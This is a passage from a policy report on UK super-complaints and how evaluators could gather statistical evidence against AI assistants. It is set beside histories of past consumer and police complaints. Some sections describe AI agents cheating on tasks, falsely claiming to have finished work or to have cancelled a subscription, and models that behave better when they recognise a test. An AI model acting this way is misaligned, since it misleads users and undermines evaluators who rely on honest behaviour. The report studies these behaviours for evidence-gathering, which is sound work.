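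Ofcom's draft listed the research methods it was interested in. Which? wanted the list removed because it looked exhaustive and could deter groups that could not afford such research. Kick It Out, an anti-discrimination charity in football, and the technology company Signify wanted to keep it so that complainants could plan ahead. Ofcom kept the list and repeated that other methods were acceptable. The list includes several kinds of survey, behavioural audits, usability testing, journey mapping, randomised trials, avatar research, machine-learning analysis, network analysis and ethnography.

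A behavioural audit is a structured inspection of what a service shows its users. In Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Online Services with Advertisement Functionalities* (2026), researchers opened accounts under fictional names on seven platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. They recorded their screens as they signed up, began to create advertisements and reported one harmless advertisement where they could. They answered a fixed set of questions about what they saw, and senior researchers checked at least a tenth of the work. Ofcom acknowledged that platforms might treat new accounts differently from long-standing ones, that the audit was a snapshot, and that it did not measure how common fraudulent advertising was.

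Evaluators could adapt this method to AI assistants fairly easily by using standard accounts, saved conversations and a fixed scoring guide. Ofcom's experience is also a fair answer to TikTok. The researchers collected their material in October and November 2025 and Ofcom published the method in July 2026, so even a well-funded regulator needed about eight months. Peer review could add many more months, and by then the developer might have withdrawn the model. Requiring that someone else can repeat the test would protect companies from bad evidence better than peer review would, and would take less time.

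The Marie Collins Foundation's objection is harder to answer. An evaluator can hand over every test conversation for checking, but a charity that relies on confidential accounts from abuse victims cannot share its evidence as openly. It is unknown how Ofcom will treat such evidence. Ofcom confirmed in July 2026, in reply to an information request, that it had not yet received any super-complaints.

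### How many tests are enough

An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer proves very little about how common the fault is. If the model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations of a certain kind, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent test conversations, or runs, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, the evaluator needs

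*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If a model fails 0.1 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 2,995 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A rate of 1 per cent takes 299 runs and a rate of 0.01 per cent takes 29,956. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a close estimate.

The formula is also useful when a developer says it could not reproduce the fault. If a model fails 4 per cent of the time, someone who tries 50 times has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If it fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance is 95 per cent. A regulator that checks an evaluator's claim by typing in a few questions could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

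Seeing a failure once shows only that it can happen. To show that it is significant, an evaluator has to estimate how often it happens. Suppose an assistant sometimes steers people who ask for help with debt to firms that charge for advice, though charities offer it free. If the evaluator runs 2,000 tests and finds steering in 80 of them, the estimated rate is 4 per cent.

Before starting, the evaluator needs a written rule for what counts as steering, because two reasonable people could differ on how to score an answer that, for example, recommends a charity first and mentions a paid firm afterwards. With thousands of answers to read, the evaluator will probably use another AI model to do the scoring. If that model catches every real case but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the acceptable answers, about half of the 80 flagged answers will be false alarms. A person can read all 80 in an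 afternoon. Someone should also read a sample of the other 1,920, in case the model missed any.

If all 80 cases are real and the runs are independent, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000)

or about 3.1 to 4.9 per cent. This is a fairly precise estimate. It would easily satisfy Meta's wish for statistical significance, although that is a weak requirement here, because nobody doubts that the rate is above zero.

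The runs may not be independent, though. Writing 2,000 realistic questions is hard work, and an evaluator might write 100 and ask each of them 20 times. If a certain wording tends to produce steering, it will do so again and again, and the later repeats will add little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if repeats of a question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. With *m* repeats of each question, the effective sample size is

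*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 runs are equivalent to 2,000 / 6.7, or about 299, independent runs. The interval widens to about 1.8 to 6.2 per cent, with the top more than three times the bottom. The developer could easily challenge a complaint that quoted the narrower interval.

Adding questions will help much more than repeating the same ones. If the evaluator wrote 500 questions and asked each one four times, it would still do 2,000 runs, but the effective sample would rise to about 1,053 and the interval would narrow to about 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. Writing good questions may cost more than running the tests, so a charity that knows how people in debt talk could contribute a lot by helping to write them.

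### From a test rate to a rate of harm

Even a precise rate of 4 per cent applies only to the evaluator's questions, which may not be typical of real conversations. Suppose the assistant steers people in 8 per cent of conversations that mention bailiffs and never in any others. If half the test questions mention bailiffs, the test rate is 4 per cent. If only a tenth of real conversations about debt mention them, the rate for real users is 0.8 per cent.

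The rate for real users is still not a rate of harm. Some people will ignore the recommendation, and some who follow it may get good service at a price they can afford. A rough estimate of the monthly loss would be

people asking about debt × rate of steering × share who pay a firm × average unnecessary cost

If 50,000 people in the UK ask the assistant about debt each month and the true steering rate is 4 per cent, it steers 2,000 of them. If a tenth of those 2,000 pay a firm £300 unnecessarily, they lose £60,000 in total. Uncertainty about the steering rate alone puts the loss anywhere from £27,000 to £93,000. If only one in 50 pays, the central estimate drops to £12,000. The total depends as much on the share who pay as on the steering rate, and the tests don't measure that share.

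To fill in the rest, the complainant would need to know how many UK users discuss debt with the assistant, how they phrase their questions, which version of the model answers them, and what they do next. The developer has most of this information or could work it out. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic researchers, used automated tools to sort more than a million conversations by subject, so counting conversations about debt should be feasible. It is harder to find out what happened to the users afterwards, and a debt charity that surveys its clients may know more about this than the developer does.

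A complainant does not need all these figures to complain. The Office of Fair Trading asked only for "an indication of the scale" of the loss, and under the police guidance the complainant should explain how it estimated the harm. An evaluator could set out the calculation, mark the numbers it had to guess, and ask the regulator to get better ones from the developer. This is riskier in financial services because the FCA insists on robust evidence. A complainant there should at least have good evidence for the failure rate and examples of real customers who lost money.

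### What comparisons can add

A model's failure rate is easier to judge alongside other models' rates on the same test. Suppose an evaluator gives AI agents from several companies the same 25 tasks, repeats each task many times, and counts how often the agents cheat. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as writing and testing a program.) The best model cheats in 1 per cent of runs, two others in 4 and 8 per cent, and the worst in 60 per cent.

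The low rates in these results show that a developer can build a capable agent that rarely cheats on these tasks, so a company whose model cheats often would struggle to argue that cheating is unavoidable. Because several companies' models cheat at least sometimes, a complainant could also present cheating as a feature of the market. It would still have to name particular models, because their rates differ so widely.

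Having only 25 tasks limits what anyone can conclude. If repeated runs of a task resembled one another as closely as the debt questions did, with a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample could never exceed 25 / 0.3, or about 83, however many times the evaluator ran each task. That sample would easily distinguish 1 per cent from 60 per cent. It would not reliably distinguish 4 per cent from 8 per cent, at least if the aim is to predict how the models would behave in other situations, though comparing the two models task by task might. A complainant would do better to rely on the big differences than to rank the models by their results.

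The complainant would also need to show that cheating harms the people its chosen regime protects. An agent that pretends to have finished work may cost a business money, but the consumer regime does not cover that loss. An agent that falsely tells a customer it has cancelled a subscription would be a better example.

### Models that change and models that recognise tests

Developers update their models often, sometimes without changing the name that users see. A new version may replace the one an evaluator is testing just as the tests finish. The evaluator should record the date of every run and, where the service reveals it, the exact model version. It should also ask the same set of questions at the start and end of the work to detect any change in between.

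A short retest just before submission would help meet the requirement that evidence be current. If the debt assistant still fails 4 per cent of the time, 300 independent runs should produce about 12 failures, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 200,000. If the retest produces none, the failure rate has probably fallen below 1 per cent and the evaluator should reconsider the complaint. Which?'s point about old evidence applies here, since the retest can show whether the feature has changed.

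The retest should use new questions, because a developer that has seen the original ones may have corrected little beyond those answers. Keeping questions secret is in some tension with the duty to let Ofcom check the evidence, but the evaluator can give Ofcom the full set and withhold part of it from any public version.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models have improved greatly since then, so an evaluator should assume that the latest ones can spot a clumsy test.

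If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the measured failure rate will be too low and the complaint will understate the problem. This need not defeat the complaint, and it weakens a developer's defence more, because a clean result on the developer's own tests may show only that the model recognised them. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model treats an obviously artificial question as a game and gives a worse answer than it would give to a real person in trouble.

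An evaluator can look for both effects by writing two versions of each question, one plainly artificial and one as close as possible to a real user's message, and comparing the results. The evaluator should also test the product the public uses. Developers offer programmers a direct connection to their models, which makes large tests much easier, but the consumer product may add its own instructions, filters and memory of earlier conversations. Ofcom's warning that new accounts may not receive the same treatment as established ones also applies to assistants with a memory.

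### Permission to test

Large-scale testing may break a company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman et al., 2024) argued that the rules AI companies use against misuse also discourage honest safety research. Some researchers feared that a company would suspend their accounts or sue them. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice has to ask for it, and an automated system may not distinguish the evaluator from someone who wants to use the answer.

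*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, March 2025) proposes a broader system for reporting flaws in AI models, based partly on practice in software security. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports about many kinds of flaw, and promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared body would pass reports on to other companies, because the same flaw often appears in several models. The paper also includes a standard report that covers the version of the system, when the flaw occurred, what happened and how to reproduce it, which policy or reasonable expectation it breaches, and how severe and common it might be.

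This standard report would meet much of Ofcom's evidence rule because it lets the regulator check a claim and repeat the test. A super-complaint needs more detail than the report gives about the people affected and the scale of the harm. An evaluator could attach its flaw reports as technical evidence, along with the developer's replies. The Payment Systems Regulator asks complainants what they have already done about a problem, and a flaw report that the developer ignored for three months would be a good answer.

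TikTok wanted Ofcom to require complainants to notify the platform before complaining, but Ofcom did not add this requirement. The OSA Network and Reset Tech had said that contacting a platform first could be unsafe or unrealistic, for instance when a whistleblower was involved. With AI models, an early warning may also lead the developer to fix the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault. An evaluator that reports a flaw to the developer first should therefore withhold some of its test questions.

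Legal protection for testers has improved somewhat since Longpre and colleagues wrote. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) promise to give some external evaluators free access to their most powerful models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results, if the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting users' data and following the company's disclosure policy. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. It also concerns the most serious risks from the most advanced models, not harms like poor debt advice from a shopping assistant.

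Britain's 2025 super-complaint regulations do not prevent a company from closing a complainant's accounts or suing it for breach of contract. A charity that cannot take that risk could ask its clients to share conversations they have already had with the assistant. These would show how the model behaves in ordinary use, which may differ from how it behaves when it detects a test, and the clients could explain what they did next. But people who have had a bad experience are more likely to come forward, so the charity could not use their conversations to estimate how often the fault occurs. It would still need an evaluator for that, or a regulator willing to ask the developer for a random sample of conversations.

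## How long regulators have to answer and how long they take

Regulators of consumer markets, financial services and payment systems have 90 days to answer a super-complaint. Ofcom normally has 120, and the police bodies have no final deadline. But a regulator might just announce more work in its answer, so people can wait years longer for any rule that protects them.

### The 90-day clock

Section 11 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* gives the CMA 90 days to respond to a super-complaint, counted from the day after it receives the complaint. If a complaint arrives on 1 March, the response is due by 30 May. The section does not allow the CMA to pause this period, but a minister can change its length by order.

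Ninety days is enough time to read the evidence, question some firms and decide what to do next, but not to carry out a full inquiry. The same Act gives the CMA up to 12 months for a market study and normally 18 months for a market investigation. A complaint that went through both could therefore take almost three years to produce final conclusions, even if the CMA met every deadline. The CMA would then need more time to write a binding order.

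### Ofcom's two clocks

The eligibility check takes up to 30 days, or 15 for a returning complainant. Ofcom then has 90 days to decide whether the complaint is admissible and to respond. The standard total is therefore 120 or 105 days, as the House of Lords heard in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 15th July 2025* (2025).

Some respondents to the UK Government's consultation objected that other regulators answer sooner. They suggested letting organisations prove their eligibility while they were still writing the complaint, or fitting both stages into 90 days. The government kept the extra 30 days and added the shorter check for returning complainants. The extra month is a minor delay compared with the more than two and a half years that the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute waited to join the consumer list.

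Accepting an organisation early does not bring Ofcom's final deadline forward. Under *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*, the 90 days start only when the full 30 or 15 days have ended. The government's consultation response instead describes the 90 days as starting once Ofcom has decided the organisation is eligible. If Ofcom receives a first complaint on 1 March and accepts the organisation a week later, its response is still due by 29 June, not 6 June.

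There may also be a delay before the first response period starts. Ofcom sends organisations its submission template after they fill in an expression-of-interest form, and it counts the 30 days from when it receives the completed template and the evidence. The government had dropped a plan to make complainants give 30 days' notice. Ofcom's form also gives it advance notice, but with no minimum wait.

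Ofcom can pause either clock only while it waits for information it needs from the complainant. If it asks a question on 10 March and receives the reply on 24 March, it can add 14 days. The regulations do not limit the number or length of pauses, but Ofcom may reject a complaint if the complainant takes unreasonably long to reply and Ofcom cannot continue without the information.

Kick It Out and Signify wanted each pause limited to 30 days unless Ofcom explained the delay, and Which? wanted Ofcom to get the complainant's written agreement before pausing. TikTok wanted more opportunities to pause, including when companies had questions. Ofcom accepted none of these proposals, but it agreed to ask for information informally where appropriate before deciding whether to pause.

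A company therefore cannot delay Ofcom's response by being slow to hand over its records. This rule protects complainants, but when the complaint is about an AI model, the developer has most of the information about how people use it. By its deadline, Ofcom might have seen too little of that information to say anything except that it would investigate.

Ofcom also thinks it unlikely that it could finish enforcement action within the 90 days, since it would first have to send the company a provisional notice and consider its reply. The public may hear about the complaint much earlier, because Ofcom will usually publish the complainant's name and a summary of the issues after the eligibility check.

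### No final deadline for police complaints

The police inspectorate acknowledges a super-complaint within five working days. If the complaint is eligible, the inspectorate writes to the complainant every 56 working days (about 11 weeks) to explain what the investigators have done and what they will do next. The UK Government guidance sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. Under the guidance, designated bodies should give at least six weeks' notice before they complain, and investigators may prioritise among complaints that arrive together.

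In July 2025 the three police bodies promised "timely" investigations in the IOPC's *Memorandum of understanding* but did not define the word. The Centre for Women's Justice filed a super-complaint on 15 December that year about the length of police investigations into sexual offences, and the UK Government announced 45 days later that the complaint was eligible. *Terms of reference* (2026), which the three bodies updated in May, states that they will focus on police investigations lasting more than three years, but gives no date for completing the super-complaint investigation.

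### Limits on complaining again

An organisation can normally make one online safety super-complaint every six months, counting from the day Ofcom received the last one. A complaint that fails still counts, unless Ofcom rejected it solely for breaking this rule. An AI evaluator that Ofcom found ineligible after 30 days would have to wait another five months before trying again.

An organisation can withdraw a complaint that Ofcom has not yet answered and replace it with a different one. If Ofcom has already accepted the organisation, the 90 days start again when the new complaint arrives. If Ofcom rejected a complaint because a court or another regulator was considering the matter, the organisation can resubmit it once the court or regulator has finished.

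For two years after Ofcom publishes its response to a complaint, it may reject another that merely repeats the substance of the first, even from a different organisation, unless circumstances have materially changed. Ofcom can still choose to consider the repeat. The police guidance is stricter and has no two-year limit, so investigators will not look at the same matter again until there has been a material change.

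If Ofcom rejects an eligible organisation's complaint because the evidence is poor, it could later use the two-year rule against a better-prepared complaint on the same subject from any organisation. There is no right of appeal against the first decision. Organisations with similar concerns would benefit from comparing their evidence before any of them files.

Platforms and charities disagreed about these limits. TikTok wanted organisations to complain only once a year, to prevent "vexatious and frivolous claims". The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material online, feared that even six months was too long because online harms changed so quickly. The Marie Collins Foundation wanted Ofcom to reconsider an issue after even small changes, if they were significant. Ofcom replied that only the government could alter the limits, and it declined to give examples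 of a material change.

### The request for an urgent route

Several groups asked Ofcom for a faster procedure when people were in immediate danger. The Antisemitism Policy Trust wanted urgent complaints "streamlined even further". The OSA Network wanted exemptions from the limits on repeated complaints, citing elections and new technology as cases where the rules could get in the way. Reset Tech proposed letting an organisation pause its first complaint, rather than withdraw it, while Ofcom dealt with an urgent second one.

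Ofcom refused to create an urgent route within the procedure because its guidance could not change time limits set by the regulations. It said an organisation could instead send Ofcom evidence of an urgent harm informally, or support a super-complaint led by another organisation that had not complained in the previous six months.

Ofcom was right about its powers. Its deadlines are maximums, so it can respond to a super-complaint in a week, and it can open an enforcement investigation at any time. But it does not have to hurry, and informal evidence does not entitle the sender to a reasoned public response. An organisation with an urgent case should probably send the evidence informally on the first day and also file a super-complaint, so that Ofcom eventually has to respond in public.

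This doesn't help an organisation that has already made a complaint. Suppose an evaluator complains in March that an AI assistant gives poor debt advice, then discovers in May that it also encourages some users to stop taking essential medicines. The evaluator has to withdraw the debt complaint, find another organisation to lead the new one, or rely on the informal route. If it withdraws the debt complaint and submits the new one, it will normally have to wait six months from the date of the new complaint before it can resubmit the debt complaint.

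### Measured times

The table gives the calendar days from when an organisation filed its complaint to when the regulator published its response. For police complaints, the response is the final investigation report. Rows with only a month for either date give the interval to the nearest month.

The last column shows the time from when a complaint was filed to when a rule first required all the firms concerned to change the practice at issue. Voluntary codes do not count, nor do rules that only required firms to give customers more information.

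| Complaint | Filed | Response | Time to response | First binding change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment protection insurance (Citizens Advice) | September 2005 | December 2005 | 3 months | 2012, more than 6 years after filing |
| Payment fraud (Which?) | 23 September 2016 | 16 December 2016 | 84 days | October 2024, 8 years after filing |
| Loyalty penalty (Citizens Advice) | 28 September 2018 | 19 December 2018 | 82 days | January 2022, 3 years and 3 months after filing, for home and motor insurance only |
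| Home and travel insurance (Which?) | 23 September 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 86 days | None with the response |
| Police sharing of immigration data (Liberty and Southall Black Sisters) | 18 December 2018 | 17 December 2020 | 730 days | Recommendations only |
| Police protection of women and girls (Centre for Women's Justice) | 19 March 2019 | 24 August 2021 | 889 days | Recommendations only |
| Police response to modern slavery (Hestia) | 25 March 2019 | 26 May 2021 | 793 days | Recommendations only |
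| Domestic abuse by police officers (Centre for Women's Justice) | March 2020 | June 2022 | 27 months | Recommendations only |
| Police response to sexual abuse of ethnic minority victims (Tees Valley Inclusion Project) | August 2020 | December 2022 | 28 months | Recommendations only |
| Stop and search (Criminal Justice Alliance) | May 2021 | December 2023 | 31 months | Recommendations only |
| Police response to stalking (Suzy Lamplugh Trust) | November 2022 | 27 September 2024 | 22 months | Recommendations only |

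The dates for the immigration complaint come from Sussex Police and Nottinghamshire PCC's *A&I Report* (2022), those for the protection of women and girls from HMICFRS's *A duty to protect* (2021), and those for stalking from Kent Police. For the modern slavery complaint, HMICFRS's *Report on Hestia's super-complaint on the police response to victims* (2021) gives the filing date as 25 March 2019, but HMICFRS elsewhere gives 31 May, which would reduce the interval to 726 days.

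Regulators answered all four complaints with a 90-day deadline on time. For the three with exact dates, they responded between four and eight days before the deadline, which suggests that they use nearly all the time allowed. The seven police complaints took between 22 and 31 months, with a median of 27 or 28. If the pending complaint about sexual offence investigations takes as long, the report will appear in spring 2028, after about ten progress letters.

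This comparison is a little unfair to the police bodies. Their reports contain the findings of a finished investigation, whereas the CMA or FCA can meet its deadline by announcing that it will start one. A 90-day limit on police complaints would produce earlier responses, but they would probably contain much less.

The deadlines also did little to speed up the remedies. Which? received a response to its payment fraud complaint in 84 days, but banks and other payment firms did not have to refund most victims until eight years after the complaint. The loyalty penalty complaint led to a binding change much sooner, but only for part of what Citizens Advice had complained about. These are some of the best-known consumer and financial complaints, so the typical complaint may well have achieved less.

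Responses to recommendations about policing can also be slow, and change can take longer still. The UK Government published responses to the immigration report's recommendations in February 2022, 14 months after the report and more than three years after the complaint. Responses to the stalking report took just over three months, according to the change log of the government web page *Super-complaint on the police response to stalking* (2022). Three years after complaining about the police response to modern slavery, Hestia thought that "woefully little action" had followed.

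### Complaints about models that have changed

The earlier complaints mostly concerned practices that changed slowly. Insurers were still charging loyal customers more when the CMA responded to Citizens Advice, and many were still doing so three years later. A fault in an AI model may disappear or change before the regulator finishes its first checks.

A developer that releases four models every seven weeks would release about ten in the 120 days Ofcom normally has to respond. But a new release does not always replace an old one. Developers often sell several models at once, and businesses may keep using an older version in their own products after the developer's chatbot has moved to a newer one.

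A complaint about a withdrawn version is still worth answering if the new version has the same fault. A short retest can show this, as in the debt assistant example, and the complainant should offer to repeat it while the regulator considers the complaint. The complaint also remains useful if the old version caused losses that people could still recover, such as the £300 a user paid for unnecessary debt advice.

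It is less clear what a regulator should do when the fault has gone and nobody has a claim for compensation. If the developer can show what caused the fault and how it was fixed, a brief response from the regulator should be enough. If the developer cannot explain why the fault disappeared, the fault may return in the next version, and the regulator has a reason to ask how the developer tests its models before release. The regulator may also need the developer to keep a copy of the old version, because outsiders can no longer test it.

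How long a complaint stays relevant depends on whether it concerns the model, the product or the developer's practice. A complaint about one version is the easiest to prove, because the evaluator can record exactly what it tested, but also the easiest for the developer to make obsolete. It may still be the right choice when many companies have built products on the same model, since the fault could affect all of them.

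A complaint about the product, such as "this assistant's recommendations to people in debt", can remain valid after the model changes. It also fits the *Online Safety Act 2023* better, because the Act refers to features of services and the conduct of the companies that provide them, and a model is only one part of a service. The developer could still respond that its latest update fixed the problem.

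A complaint about a developer's practice would stay relevant longest. For example, an evaluator could complain that a developer repeatedly updates its assistant without checking the advice it gives to people in debt. This is hard to prove because the evaluator cannot see which checks the developer ran, but finding the same fault in three successive versions would be good evidence that the checks were missing or inadequate.

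For most faults, the best approach is probably to complain about the product, use the tested versions as evidence, and ask the regulator to examine the practice behind them. The two-year rule is a reason not to make the complaint too broad. If Ofcom responded to a complaint about all of an assistant's financial advice, it could treat a later complaint about the assistant's pension advice as a repeat. The complainant could argue that a new model was a material change, but a developer that released one every few weeks would reply that new models were normal. Evidence that a fault had returned after the developer claimed to have fixed it would be much more persuasive.

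## What consumer super-complaints changed

Consumer bodies made at least 15 super-complaints to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) and its successor, the CMA, between 2001 and 2018. Seven were about financial products, such as home credit, payment protection insurance and travel money (Osborne Clarke, 2011). The table lists the other eight. The OFT received none in its final year (*OFT Annual Report and Accounts 2013 to 2014*), and the CMA received its first a year after it took over (Norton Rose Fulbright, *CMA responds to Which? super-complaint on grocery sector pricing practices*, 2015).

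The last column gives the strongest measure that followed each complaint, whether or not the complaint caused it.

| Complaint | Complainant | Year | First response | Strongest measure that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private dentistry | Consumers' Association | 2001 | Market study | Market study |
| Doorstep selling | Citizens Advice | 2002 | Market study | New law |
| Care homes | Consumers' Association | 2003 | Market study | Market study |
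| Scottish legal services | Which? | 2007 | Recommendations to government | New law |
| Pub supply ties | Campaign for Real Ale | 2009 | No action | No action by the OFT; a law to protect tenants came by another route |
| Card payment surcharges | Which? | 2011 | Recommendations, with a threat of enforcement | New law |
| Grocery pricing | Which? | 2015 | Guidance and voluntary change | Guidance and voluntary change |
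| Loyalty penalty | Citizens Advice | 2018 | Recommendations to government and regulators | New binding rules |

None of these eight led to a market investigation, but some of the financial complaints did. The Independent reported that the OFT passed the home credit complaint to the Competition Commission after six months of work. Outside finance, someone other than the regulator that received the complaint usually had to make the binding change. After the doorstep selling complaint, for example, the OFT recommended extending the cooling-off period to customers who had invited a salesperson into their home, and ministers changed the law in 2008.

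### Pub supply ties: a refusal and an appeal

The Campaign for Real Ale (CAMRA) complained in July 2009 about the "beer tie", a contract term that requires a pub's tenant to buy beer only from the company that owns the pub. CAMRA alleged that pub companies used the tie to charge tenants inflated prices and rents, which drinkers ended up paying for. It also alleged that the tie shut out brewers who could not sell to these pubs directly.

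About 54 per cent of UK pubs had such a tie, and CAMRA calculated that it cost consumers around £2.5 billion a year, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Summary of Application under Section 179 of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2009). CAMRA wanted the OFT to carry out a market study and then consider accepting legally binding promises from the industry.

The OFT decided on 22 October 2009 to take no action. It reasoned that pubs competed with one another for customers, so a company that overcharged its tenants could not easily make drinkers pay more. CAMRA replied that prices were rising and seven pubs were closing every day, and asked the government to refer the matter to the Competition Commission (Beer-Pages, *OFT rejects CAMRA pubco complaint*, 2009).

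CAMRA also went to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. Under section 179 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the tribunal can review a decision not to refer a market for investigation. It considers whether the regulator acted lawfully, reasonably and fairly, not whether the tribunal would have made the same decision. If the regulator did not act this way, the tribunal can quash the decision and tell the regulator to reconsider.

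The application, filed on 22 December 2009, made five criticisms of the OFT:

- It had not properly analysed competition between pubs at a local level.
- Its reasoning about the wholesale beer market was illogical.
- It had no evidence that tenants benefited from the tie.
- It had reached its conclusion about competition between pubs without asking CAMRA for more information.
- It had applied the wrong legal threshold when deciding how to respond.

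Going to court was expensive enough that CAMRA asked the public for money, according to Beer-Pages' *CAMRA to challenge OFT ruling on pubs* (2009). The British Beer and Pub Association, which represents the industry, asked to join the case.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal never heard the arguments. Its *Order* (2010) paused the proceedings on 4 February, and the OFT opened a consultation on its own findings the next day. The OFT maintained that it could defend the appeal, but thought a consultation would use both sides' resources better. More than 40 organisations and individuals responded, and the OFT did further analysis.

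In October 2010 the Office of Fair Trading reached the same conclusion as before. According to its *OFT announces outcome of CAMRA super-complaint consultation*, competition stopped pub companies from using the tie to push beer prices above competitive levels, and tied pubs still offered a wide choice of beers. CAMRA withdrew its case the following February. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order* (2011) awarded no costs, so each side paid its own.

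CAMRA's appeal therefore got it a second hearing from the OFT and a chance to answer the OFT's reasoning, but the result didn't change. The appeal also produced no ruling on how badly a regulator must handle a super-complaint before the tribunal will intervene. CAMRA could appeal to the tribunal only because it was challenging a refusal to refer a market. A complainant that wanted some other action, such as enforcement against one company, would normally have to seek judicial review in the ordinary courts.

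Pub tenants eventually got a new law anyway. Parliamentary committees criticised the pub companies in 2004 and April 2009, before CAMRA complained, and again in 2010 and 2011 (Morning Advertiser, *Pub industry statutory code*, 2014). In late 2011 ministers still refused to give the industry's code of practice legal force, noting that the OFT had found no evidence that the tie caused competition problems (SLTN, *Tenants' dismay at pubco response*, 2011).

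Ministers changed their minds in 2013, after asking for evidence on how self-regulation was working. The UK Government's *Pub Companies and Tenants* (2013) reported that 46 per cent of tied publicans earned less than £15,000 a year, compared with 23 per cent of those without a tie. It proposed a statutory code and an independent adjudicator, and estimated that these would transfer £102 million a year from pub companies to tenants. Vince Cable, the business secretary, still accepted the OFT's view of competition. He told the industry in *Tenanted Pub Company Summit* that there was "no robust evidence" that the tie itself was causing problems in the market, but he thought tenants needed protection from unfair treatment. The code took effect in 2016.

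Without the super-complaint, the code would probably have come at about the same time, or possibly a little earlier. The committees and tenants had been pressing for reform for years, while CAMRA's complaint gave opponents an official finding to quote. Other complainants run the same risk, because a regulator rejects a case in a public document, which others may read as clearing the industry of more than the regulator examined.

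The consumer procedure also suited the problem poorly because it required CAMRA to show harm to drinkers, while the strongest evidence concerned tenants, who are businesses. CAMRA continued to press for a wider choice of beer after the code began. Its *Government Review "missed opportunity" to improve choice of local and independent beers* criticised ministers for leaving the code unchanged after a later review.

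### Card surcharges: a ban that was already on its way

On 30 March 2011 Which? complained about the fees that companies, especially airlines, added when customers paid by card. It put the cost of processing a payment at no more than 16p for a debit card and 1.8 per cent of the price for a credit card. Most low-cost airlines charged several pounds, and some charged it for each passenger on each flight even though there was only one payment to process, according to Europe Economics' *The surcharges super complaint* (2023).

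Which? wanted companies to limit payment surcharges to the cost of processing the payment, and to show the fee at the start. It had announced in February that it planned to complain, according to its *Super-complaint* (2011), and more than 42,000 people signed a petition against the surcharges.

The OFT largely agreed. It found widespread "drip pricing", in which a company adds charges only after the customer has filled in several web pages. It estimated that UK consumers spent £300 million a year on airline payment surcharges. Mondaq's *Airline payment surcharges update* reported that 91 per cent of consumers in the OFT's survey objected to debit card charges and 87 per cent to credit card charges.

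The OFT recommended that the government ban surcharges on debit cards because, according to MoneySavingExpert, the OFT could not make companies stop charging them. But it could use existing consumer law against airlines that hid the charges until late in a booking, and it told companies to change voluntarily or risk enforcement.

Many airlines did not change their practices. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that Which? estimated passengers had paid another £18 million in debit card surcharges in the weeks after the OFT's response, and that Lufthansa and Swiss had announced a new £4.50 fee for card bookings. In September the OFT opened an investigation into 14 airlines that had not followed its recommendations, according to its *Airlines payment card surcharges investigation*. Twelve airlines agreed in 2012 to stop adding debit card surcharges and to make their credit card charges easier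 to find.

The wider ban took effect on 6 April 2013 through *The Consumer Rights (Payment Surcharges) Regulations 2012* (2012). It stopped traders in most sectors of the economy from setting payment surcharges higher than what it cost them to accept the payment method.

The Which? super-complaint probably brought Britain's ban on excessive payment surcharges forward by about 14 months, but Britain would have had a ban of this kind without it. In October 2011 the European Union adopted a consumer rights directive that required every member state to ban excessive surcharges by June 2014. An impact assessment by the UK Government (2012) described the British ban as a way of implementing that directive, and the UK Government's *Consultation on the early implementation of a ban on above cost payment surcharges* (2012) sought views on introducing it before the deadline.

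Which? deserves more credit for the airline agreement. It came almost two years before the European deadline, and the OFT investigated because companies had ignored its response to the complaint. The OFT estimated airline surcharges at £300 million a year, so they would have totalled a little under £600 million over those two years. Passengers must have saved much less than that, since credit card charges continued and airlines could raise fares to replace the lost surcharges. Even if fares rose, passengers could compare prices more easily.

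The content of the law came from a European directive. The OFT had wanted to end debit card surcharges altogether, but the 2013 ban still allowed companies to pass on their costs. The ban had "limited effect", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Guidance on the Consumer Rights (Payment Surcharges) Regulations 2012*. In January 2018, a second European directive replaced it with a complete ban on surcharges for consumer debit and credit cards.

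### Grocery pricing: mostly guidance

Which? complained to the CMA in April 2015 about supermarket prices. It objected to special offers that were no better than the normal price, packs that shrank while the price stayed the same, and unit prices (per kilogram or litre) that were hard to compare. It was also concerned that price-matching schemes discouraged people from shopping around, although the schemes did not cover everything in a store that might sell 30,000 products.

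Which? supported its complaint with its own research into supermarket offers, which it said had repeatedly found practices that broke consumer law. The CMA could have opened a market study or taken enforcement action. *CMA receives super-complaint from Which?* also listed milder outcomes, including better information for shoppers and "a clean bill of health".

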